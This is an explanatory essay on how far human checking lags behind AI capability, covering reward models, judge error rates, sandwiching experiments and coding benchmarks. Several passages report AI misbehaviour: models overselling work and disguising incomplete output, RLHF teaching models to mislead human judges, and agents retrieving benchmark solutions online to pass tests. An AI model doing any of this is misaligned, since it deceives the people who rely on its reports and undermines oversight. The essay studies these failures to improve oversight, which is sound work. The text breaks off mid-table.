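# The gap between what AI models can do and what people can check

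## Solving a task and checking the answer

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions, write software, prove theorems and draft documents on request. Some of their answers are wrong, so a person who wants to rely on one has to check it first or trust someone else who has. For example, a programmer runs and reads the code, and a mathematician works through the proof. For the first few years this was manageable because the checkers could usually do the task better than the model, but that is no longer true for a growing number of tasks.

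The *capability frontier* is the hardest tasks of a given kind that a model completes correctly at a stated rate, such as nine times in ten. The *checking frontier* is the hardest tasks of that kind on which people can tell right answers from wrong ones at a stated rate and with stated resources. The definition includes resources because a team of specialists with a year can check things that a reviewer with ten minutes cannot.

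In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023) sketched task difficulty against AI progress and expected the two frontiers to move apart. In his sketch, models can do increasingly difficult tasks, while the difficulty of what people can reliably evaluate stays flat. He thought training on human ratings would start failing somewhere past the point where the lines cross. The sketch wasn't based on data, and its single line for difficulty hides differences between tasks. The frontiers could separate in economic policy and stay together in sudoku. People's ability to check answers can also change. Tools can raise it (Leike proposed giving the checkers AI assistants), and the way models are trained can lower it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to judge a model's solution to a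 grade-school maths problem. Their accuracy fell as the model trained for correctness alone. So a gap can open because models improve while people don't get better at checking, or because the answers become harder to read.

### Three ways checking fails

"We can't check this" covers three situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes nobody can check the answer directly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of whether an advanced AI would misbehave if it had the chance to do serious harm. No one can safely give it that chance and watch, so researchers study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can learn from them.

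Sometimes people could check an answer, but doing so would take too much time or money. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-written results on open mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the computing cost of each at 100 to 1,000 dollars. A specialist may be able to referee one such paper, but not hundreds. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model this situation. They assume that the cost of automating a task falls with computing power, while the need for human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. In their model, a growing amount of work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They conclude that the gap is widening, but this follows fairly directly from their assumptions about the two costs, so the model is better at describing the problem than at showing how common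 it is.

People sometimes check an answer, feel sure of their verdict, and are wrong. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from its author's own experience, that models oversell their work, play down problems and make sloppy or incomplete output look finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. A reviewer who checks the work by trusting the model's account of it can therefore accept a wrong answer. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right. Computing it requires *ground truth*, a correct verdict that does not depend on the judge.

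Money helps when checking is expensive, but it helps much less when reviewers are confidently wrong, since ten reviewers with the same blind spot will mostly reach the same wrong verdict. Confident error is also the hardest of these failures for reviewers to notice in themselves, because a reviewer who cannot check an answer, or cannot afford to, knows it.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

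Solving a sudoku means searching through many possible fillings, while checking a finished one means testing a single filling against the rules. Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the security of online traffic depends on problems whose solutions take a split second to verify but are practically impossible to find. This asymmetry between solving and checking also appears in calculus, where someone who has guessed the solution to a differential equation can check it by substituting it back into the equation.

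A recent example is the Jacobian conjecture, an old and well-known problem in algebraic geometry. It concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volume near each point. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible close to that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, then the whole map can be reversed, also using only polynomials. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a map in three variables for which this is false. In the announcement, Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos,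 Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026).

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the whole thing. The map $F$ sends $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ to the three numbers

$$(1+z_1z_2)^3z_3+z_2^2(1+z_1z_2)(4+3z_1z_2),$$

$$z_2+3z_1(1+z_1z_2)^2z_3+3z_1z_2^2(4+3z_1z_2),$$

$$2z_1-3z_1^2z_2-z_1^3z_3.$$

The check has two parts. The determinant comes out as $-2$ everywhere, which is a routine if tedious calculation. Then the points $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ all land on $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. A reader with a pencil can confirm the middle one. There $z_1z_2=-\tfrac32$, so the three numbers are $-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14$, then $-\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0$, then $2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$. A map that sends three points to one place has no inverse, and that finishes the conjecture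 in three dimensions and above. (As of Tao's post, two dimensions remained open.)

Finding the map is much harder than checking it. Its three polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree as high as 18, and 1,329 coefficients had to vanish to leave a constant. A generic polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao judged it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find such a map. Yet Ramos and colleagues dated their computer verification the day of the announcement. Checking the example did not explain why it works. Tao spent most of his post trying to explain that, and he still lacked a fully satisfactory geometric reason for one step.

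The answer was easier to check largely because the conjecture was a claim about every map of a certain kind, which a single counterexample can refute. If the conjecture had been true, a proof would have had to cover all such maps, and a checker would have had to follow every step. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results.

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the sum of two 900-digit numbers as an example of an answer that takes as much work to check as to produce. Casting out nines, a shortcut that compares remainders after division by nine, still requires reading every digit and accepts about one in nine random wrong answers. Wei also includes some data-processing programs, because following another person's code can take as long as writing one's own. Checking can also take longer than producing the answer, as with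 fact-checking an essay or spending years testing a diet that took one sentence to propose.

The same piece of work can be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. A programmer can confirm that a program crashes on a particular input by running it on that input. Confirming that the program never crashes is harder because the claim covers every possible input. Wei seems to understate this difficulty in one of his own examples. He writes that a layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram works, but a layperson can see only that the photos load, not whether the site leaks passwords.

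People can also make a task easier to check than to solve by shifting the effort of checking to whoever writes an answer key or a set of tests in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of tests lets a machine assess code that would be tedious to read.

### How a judgment becomes a reward

Checking also matters before anyone uses a model, because developers train models on the results of checks. In this method, called *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts, and each attempt receives a score called a reward. The source of the score varies, but the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

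In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from people by way of a second model. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out what happens next:

1. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer.
2. Developers train a *reward model* on those comparisons. It reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number, $r$.
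3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards higher scores.

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

A score difference of 1 corresponds to raters choosing A about 73 percent of the time, and a difference of 2 to about 88 percent. Developers train the reward model to produce scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, they train the language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving far from its original behavior. They add the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for the raters' judgment, and a language model that optimizes hard against it finds outputs that it mistakenly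 scores highly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

No step in this procedure compares answers with the truth. The reward model learns what raters prefer, so if they prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, it will score the wrong answer higher. *Oversight-dependent training* is training whose reward comes from human judgments of outputs, or from a model built to imitate those judgments.

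A *verifiable reward* comes from a program. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training with both this kind of reward and a reward model. For certain maths problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, where a simple rule could check it. For programming puzzles, a compiler and test cases checked the code. For creative writing, which has no reference answer, the reward model scored the output. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a later model trained with rule-based rewards alone, mixed languages in its answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DeepSeek added preference training in the later stages of its successor's training to fix the prose. A model trained with both methods therefore gets some of its abilities from programs and some from people's opinions, and a user cannot easily tell which shaped a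 given answer.

Checking answers with a program still depends on people, who choose the problems and write the tests. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong: the written requirements may miss what people wanted, and the simplified environment in which a test runs may differ from the real world.

### Wei's claim, and what it predicts

Wei drew a general rule from all this, which he named verifier's law. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make training easy:

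- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict tracks quality closely;
- solutions can be ranked, so that a better one earns more than a merely passable one.

Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei observes, benchmarks that are hard to verify tend not to become popular, so the record contains few cases that could count against him. The mechanism is more persuasive, because a model can learn a lot from many attempts that are each scored quickly and accurately.

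Taken literally, the law is rather reassuring about the gap. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. Models would then be strongest on tasks where people, or their programs, can also check difficult work.

A gap can still open in at least two ways. First, a check available in training may be missing in use. A model can practise on problems with answer keys and then take on a problem that has none. Something like this has already happened in mathematics, where 58 percent of OpenAI's October results came without a complete machine-checkable proof. Second, a check may agree closely with quality on ordinary answers but stop agreeing once a model has practised against it many times. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) therefore adds a condition missing from Wei's list. It says a good verifier should be sound, take few resources to run, and be robust under optimization,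 meaning that a model training against it cannot systematically collect reward for false claims. According to that paper, verifiers with all three properties exist only where formal rules determine whether an answer is correct, as in proof checking, program execution and games.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Much useful work has no such rules. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum. A *crisp task* has clear criteria for success on which experts reliably agree, such as writing the code for an experiment. A crisp task can still be hard to check. A proof of several hundred pages is either valid or invalid, but a specialist may need months to find out which.

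A *fuzzy task* lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Identifying what is in a photograph is fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes something a bus, but people are very good at telling whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues say writing is also a fuzzy task that people can rate reliably enough for models to train on, and they think this explains why models already write well. If they are right, "verify" in verifier's law has to include a person recognizing a good answer by looking at it.

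On a *hard-to-supervise task*, human judgment of the output is wrong in systematic ways. One example is deciding what a research paper implies. If raters err at random, a developer can ask more of them and average their answers, but averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and polling more of them would not have corrected the error. It took the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to change physicists' minds.

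## How to measure whether people can check a model's work

Researchers can estimate the error rates of a person who checks answers, just as they can for a blood test. A judge can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, so measuring their accuracy takes two numbers. The false acceptance rate, $f$, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the *true acceptance rate*, $t$, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. A perfect judge has $t=1$ and $f=0$, while a judge who accepts every answer has $t=f=1$.

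A judge can have high overall accuracy without being able to check a model's work. If the model is right nine times in ten, a judge who accepts every answer without checking is 90 percent accurate.

### How many accepted answers are wrong

Someone relying on reviewed work wants to know how much of what passed review is wrong. That depends on the model as well as the judge. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are right. Out of all answers, the judge accepts a share $pt$ that are right and a share $(1-p)f$ that are wrong, so

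$$\text{wrong share of accepted answers}=\frac{(1-p)f}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

Take a judge who accepts 95 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, and give that judge 1,000 answers:

| Model is right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 855 | 40 | 4% |
| 50% of the time | 475 | 200 | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 190 | 320 | 63% |

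The judge is equally good in every row. A company could be happy with its reviewers on routine tasks, move them to tasks where the model usually fails, and end up with approved work that is mostly wrong.

Harder tasks can also make the judge worse. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 AI models judge one another's answers to problems with known solutions. On harder problems, the judges were less likely to accept right answers, but their rate of accepting wrong ones didn't consistently rise or fall. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they sometimes rejected a right answer because their own was wrong.

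### How much a model can learn from the judge

Suppose a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A right answer then gets an average reward of $t$ and a wrong one gets $f$. A common training method compares each attempt with the average for several attempts at the same problem, which is $pt+(1-p)f$ if a share $p$ of them are right. On average, a right answer scores $(1-p)(t-f)$ above that and a wrong one $p(t-f)$ below it. Both gaps depend on the difference $t-f$, which statisticians call Youden's index, or $J$. If $J$ is zero, right and wrong answers get the same average reward, so training doesn't favor either.

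The judge in the table has $J=0.55$, and so does a very strict judge who accepts 55 percent of correct answers and no wrong ones. The two give a training signal of about the same strength, but a user would much rather have the strict judge, because every answer that judge accepts is correct. A developer therefore needs to know the acceptance rates for both correct and wrong answers, not just the difference between them.

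In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) predicted that a model trained with one widely used algorithm improves when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. When they deliberately corrupted the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, its accuracy changed direction where they had predicted. Their theory also implies that a low positive $J$ only slows learning without changing the end point, which looks too optimistic. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and concluded that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. They add that false acceptances did more damage than false rejections at the same $J$.

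The bigger limitation is that the formula treats errors as random. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker solved 0.6 percent of the problems, compared with 85.6 percent when trained with a clean checker. Measuring $J$ before training gives little warning of this failure if few early answers contain the word.

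### Why agreement is not accuracy

Computing $t$ and $f$ requires ground truth, so it is tempting to measure how often judges agree instead.

Two judges who make the same mistakes agree more often than two who err independently, even though the second judge adds nothing. For example, if two judges with the rates from the table err independently when checking a model that is right half the time, they agree on 71 percent of answers, and 15 percent of the answers they both accept are wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every answer, and 30 percent of the answers they both accept are wrong.

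AI judges turn out to be fairly close to the bad case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about how one sentence bears on another: whether it follows, conflicts or neither. The nine were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1 percent of those, where independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Kohli summarizes the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, the panel is worth roughly

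$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. With $k=9$ and $\phi=0.39$ that comes to 2.2, and no number of extra judges with the same correlation would raise it above about 2.6.

Choosing better judges doesn't necessarily help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different companies, each 91 to 93 percent accurate on a set of comparisons between answers. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

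People seem to do better, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on these questions are worth between four and six independent ones. But the correct answer in that study was defined as whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so the comparison could not detect an error that most people shared, like the belief in the aether.

Agreement also rises when one judge sees the other's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial of doctors working with a language model. In a sample of its cases, the model reproduced the doctor's entire list of diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it answered second, and 3 percent when it answered first. The paper proposes that hospitals record the doctor's diagnosis before revealing the model's, then score both against a reference standard and count how often both are wrong, which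 is only possible where a reference standard exists. In a made-up example, the doctor errs in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.7 percent of cases, so a hospital that finds 1.5 percent knows that the model is less likely to be right when the doctor is wrong than its overall accuracy suggests.

### Where the right answers come from

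One way to find out whether people can check a model's work is to have specialists mark the results. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this in 2021 under the name *sandwiching*. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists then mark the results. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a model better than any specialist, except that here someone can tell them whether they succeeded.

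Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight means methods for letting people supervise models that are better than they are at the task. Participants answered specialized exam questions, and questions about 5,000-word stories that they had five minutes to consult. Working alone, they got 57 percent of the exam questions and 49 percent of the story questions right. With a chat assistant they could question freely, they got 75 and 77 percent right, about ten points better than the assistant alone. But only 81 percent of the exam answers to which the group assigned the maximum confidence, 99 percent, were right.

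That experiment was small, with results from four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded two others who had done too well without help. They also used existing answer keys instead of live experts and showed participants the correct answer after every question. Someone supervising a model on an unsolved problem would not have those answers. Researchers still use the basic design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who direct an AI to write software but can't check the code.

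Sandwiching requires an expert who is better than the model. Researchers can instead use a team with far more time than the reviewers being tested, but that may not be enough in a field where the model has passed the best specialists. Researchers can also trust answer keys too much. Gupta and Joshi report that 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of programming problems, are wrong.

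**Planted errors.** Researchers can also add known errors to good work and count how many a checker finds. This works even when nobody could list all the errors already there. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers inserted 90 mistakes into AI papers and ran an AI checker over them. It found 60 percent, including 67 percent of the mistakes in formulas and 54 percent of those in cross-references. Researchers can measure the true acceptance rate in the same way by mixing in work known to be good, such as software patches that a project has accepted.

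The share of errors people catch depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29 percent of the changes when the rating was off by two points, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four. The experts' false acceptance rate could therefore be 71 percent or 45 percent, depending on the size of the errors the researchers chose to plant. Noticing an error also didn't guarantee that the experts acted on it. They revised their own ratings 21 percent of the time after seeing a planted error, and 17 percent of the time after seeing a sound AI rating.

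Planted errors may also differ from the errors a model makes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that mistakes in AI-written research are likely to differ from human mistakes, and that training on human feedback favors mistakes that look right to human judges. Planted errors have not gone through that selection. Using a model's real errors helps, but they go out of date as models improve. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, in difficult mathematics, AI judges caught a weaker model's errors more easily than those of stronger models.

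**Solved but unpublished problems.** A mathematician who has solved a problem and told nobody can give it to a model, knowing that the solution was not in its training data. First Proof, a set of research-level questions, works this way. Such problems test cleanly whether the model can do the work, but they test the people checking it less completely. If the answer is a number, comparing it with the withheld answer shows whether it is right, but a proof that differs from the withheld one may still be valid, so someone has to referee it. There are also few such problems, each is useful only until its solution comes out, and all of them are necessarily problems that people could solve.

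**Later outcomes** sometimes show who was right. Breast cancer screening has used them for decades. A radiologist may miss a visible tumor, but many missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening round. Doctors call a cancer that turns up between screenings an *interval cancer*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used interval cancers to judge AI-supported screening in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the mammogram. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 1.76. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial's main question was whether AI support was substantially worse, and the results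 showed that it was not.

If "accepting" a mammogram means clearing it, the false acceptance rate is the share of cancers that screening missed, which was 19.5 percent with AI and 26.2 percent without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer in both groups, so $J$ was 0.79 with AI and 0.72 without. This is about as good as evidence on checking gets, because the comparison was randomized, used real cases, and didn't rely on the readers' opinions of one another to determine who was right.

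Even so, the outcome is an imperfect measure of which women had cancer. Dividing each group's interval cancer rate by the share of its cancers that screening missed gives about 7.9 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the group without AI, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly alike. So most of the improvement in the miss rate came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a little from fewer cancers turning up later. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing tumors that would have stayed hidden throughout follow-up. If so, the group without AI had similar tumors that nobody counted as missed, and its real false acceptance rate was higher than 26.2 percent.

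Some interval cancers are not a reader's mistake, because the tumor was not visible at the time of screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sorted them into real misses, cases with minimal signs, and cases where there had been nothing to see. This sorting again depends on human judgment, now made with hindsight.

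Outcomes also take a long time to observe. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and these results came out in January 2026. Developers replace language models much faster than that. Many tasks, such as giving advice that nobody follows, never produce an outcome to measure.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

In practice, $f$ depends on how often the judge expects to find something wrong, though we have so far treated it as a fixed property of the judge.

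The best evidence comes from experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Missing the target corresponds to accepting a wrong answer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies finding the same effect in radiologists and airport screeners, so training doesn't eliminate it.

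When targets are rare, people could miss more of them because they see them less well or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. It found a large shift towards answering "nothing there" and no reliable change in the ability to tell targets from other things. The direction of the shift was consistent, but its average size is probably an overestimate, since smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

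If only one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, a vague suspicion is usually a false alarm, so shifting to a stricter standard reduces the total number of mistakes. But it also lets more weapons through, which is worse overall when missing a weapon does far more harm than checking a bag again.

People's tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to undo. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting extra test cases did no better than having two people read each image.

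This means that reviewers catch a smaller share of a model's errors as the model improves. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, someone reviewing 10,000 answers would miss 350 errors if half the answers were wrong and 30 if 1 percent were wrong. The better model is clearly safer, but it makes 50 times fewer errors while the number missed falls only about twelvefold. Even that gain can disappear if the amount of work grows faster than the capacity to review it.

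Those numbers may not apply to checking a proof or a legal memo, which is quite unlike glancing at an X-ray. Caruso and colleagues also found a stronger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and reviewers of AI output seldom learn that. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start counting milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare. A reviewer of a very good model might likewise start counting smaller flaws as errors.

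We can also expect $f$ to rise because a better model's remaining errors are harder to see. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one AI judge rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong maths answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's, so $f$ rose from 32 to 83 percent. The weak model tended to contradict itself, while the stronger one carried an early mistake through consistently. With $t$ held at 95 percent, upgrading from a model that is right half the time to one that is right 70 percent of the time would raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 25 to 27 percent and lower $J$ from 0.63 to 0.12.

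Training a model on human feedback can make its wrong answers harder for people to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a model's answers were correct. The researchers paid them extra for correct verdicts and did not tell them whether an answer came from before or after the training. People accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from after it.

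All this makes $f$ harder to measure just as it becomes more important. If 1 percent of a model's answers are wrong, researchers have to verify 1,000 answers to obtain ten errors. A judge who accepts four of those ten could have a real false acceptance rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent. Reviewers look harder for errors when they expect them, so adding more errors to the test can make $f$ look lower than it is. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed 30 percent of targets when targets were rare, but only 7 percent when half the images contained one.

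## Coding: tests, code review and long tasks

Programmers were checking one another's code long before AI models wrote any, so software has unusually well-developed ways of telling good work from bad. Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare what it does with what it should do. If the tests pass, a colleague reads the change. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, the programmer submits the change as a *pull request*, and a maintainer merges it into the shared code, rejects it or asks for revisions. Coding agents, language models that can edit files and run commands by themselves, now open pull requests too. They also take on jobs that would take a programmer days, and someone then has to judge a whole project.

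### What tests let through

Running a set of tests takes very little effort and reliably catches a program that crashes or returns the wrong value on an input the tests include. Tests don't catch failures on inputs nobody thought to include, and they don't show whether the code is messy.

How much this matters depends on how often a patch passes its tests but still isn't good enough to use. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate of how often this happens, based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A model receives a project's code as it was before someone fixed the issue and writes a patch, and an automated grader runs tests on it.

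METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

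Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches from the same benchmark, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of them. METR used that rate as the baseline for good human work and divided each model's merge rate by it. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34 percent of the issues, its adjusted score is 50 percent. The test scores needed no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

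This adjustment narrowed the average gap between test scores and merge rates from 34.9 to 24.2 percentage points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 57.6 percent of issues and that maintainers would have merged their patches on about 22.7 percent. Dividing 22.7 by 0.68 gives 33.4, which is 24.2 points below the test score. So maintainers would turn down about 60 percent of the patches that passed, or about 42 percent after allowing for their inconsistency.

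Dividing by 0.68, the acceptance rate for human work, amounts to assuming that maintainers reject a third of good patches at random and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted one bad patch in five, only about 40 percent of the test-passing patches would be good, compared with 58 percent under METR's method. The 0.68 figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent, which would still leave a gap of roughly 16 to 29 points.

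The tests had a high true acceptance rate. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. The tests were weaker on false acceptance. If we take the adjusted verdicts as ground truth, the tests passed about 36 percent of the patches that maintainers shouldn't merge.

Some of the rejected patches had bad style or did not follow the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the issue, which is more worrying because the tests were meant to catch those failures. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality.

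It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but when METR kept only models that had led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this weak evidence, and I would not draw a conclusion from it either way. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, which had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise. But maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally have asked for.

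A model can also pass tests without solving the problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, agents could find solutions in a project's saved history or on the internet. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how this was fixed by hiding the history and blocking network access.

### Grading for a maintainer's approval

The models in the maintainer study are now old. Much of the newer evidence on whether patches are ready to merge comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presented a benchmark meant to capture what maintainers look for. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, for a total of at least 6,000 hours of expert time.

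For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some as *blockers*, meaning that failing them would prevent a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets. Programs check the criteria that can be tested automatically. One check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code. Those tests should fail, because a test that passes on the broken code can't detect the bug. A language model grades style and readability.

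One task asked for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the other lines directly to the error output. If a programmer later changes where warnings go, only the first line will move. The maintainer required a fix before accepting the code. No test of the program's current behavior can catch this problem, because the warnings still print correctly.

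At launch, Opus 4.8 had the best score, with 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4 percent on the hardest 50. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6 percent on the 100 hardest tasks of a revised version. Scores on the two versions aren't strictly comparable, partly because the revised one gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains. Still, that is a lot of progress in under five months.

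Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks harder again. The reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code on average, and the criteria put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one part of the code, the agent should also fix the same bug in a neighboring part. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent and the other models below 30. Since no patch can score above 100 percent, at least 45.5 percent of Opus 5.5's attempts must have cleared every blocker.

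Cognition has a stake in these numbers. In September, *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) promoted one of the company's own models by citing its score of 50.0 percent on the benchmark. The same model scored 23.9 percent on version 2.0 and dropped from third to sixth of the eight models listed. Cognition published this unfavorable result, which makes the benchmark somewhat more believable.

FrontierCode shows that people can turn much of a maintainer's judgment into checks a machine can run, though this takes effort. It also suggests that human reviewers miss problems. In 80 percent of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Changes to the task may explain some of these differences, but Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle edge cases in the merged code. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in code that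 someone had presumably reviewed and approved, and Cognition reported it to the project.

### How much of the agents' code people read

Code review can catch faults like the split warning only if someone does it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in reasonably popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61 percent had no review of any kind. Among those that did get a review, 59 percent had comments only from other AI agents, 10 percent only from people and 31 percent from both, so a person commented on about 16 percent of all the pull requests.

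It would be easy to conclude that people wave AI code through. But the comparison with human-written code in the same projects complicates that. These are shares of all pull requests in each group, calculated from their counts:

| Reviewed by | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, shared projects | People's pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
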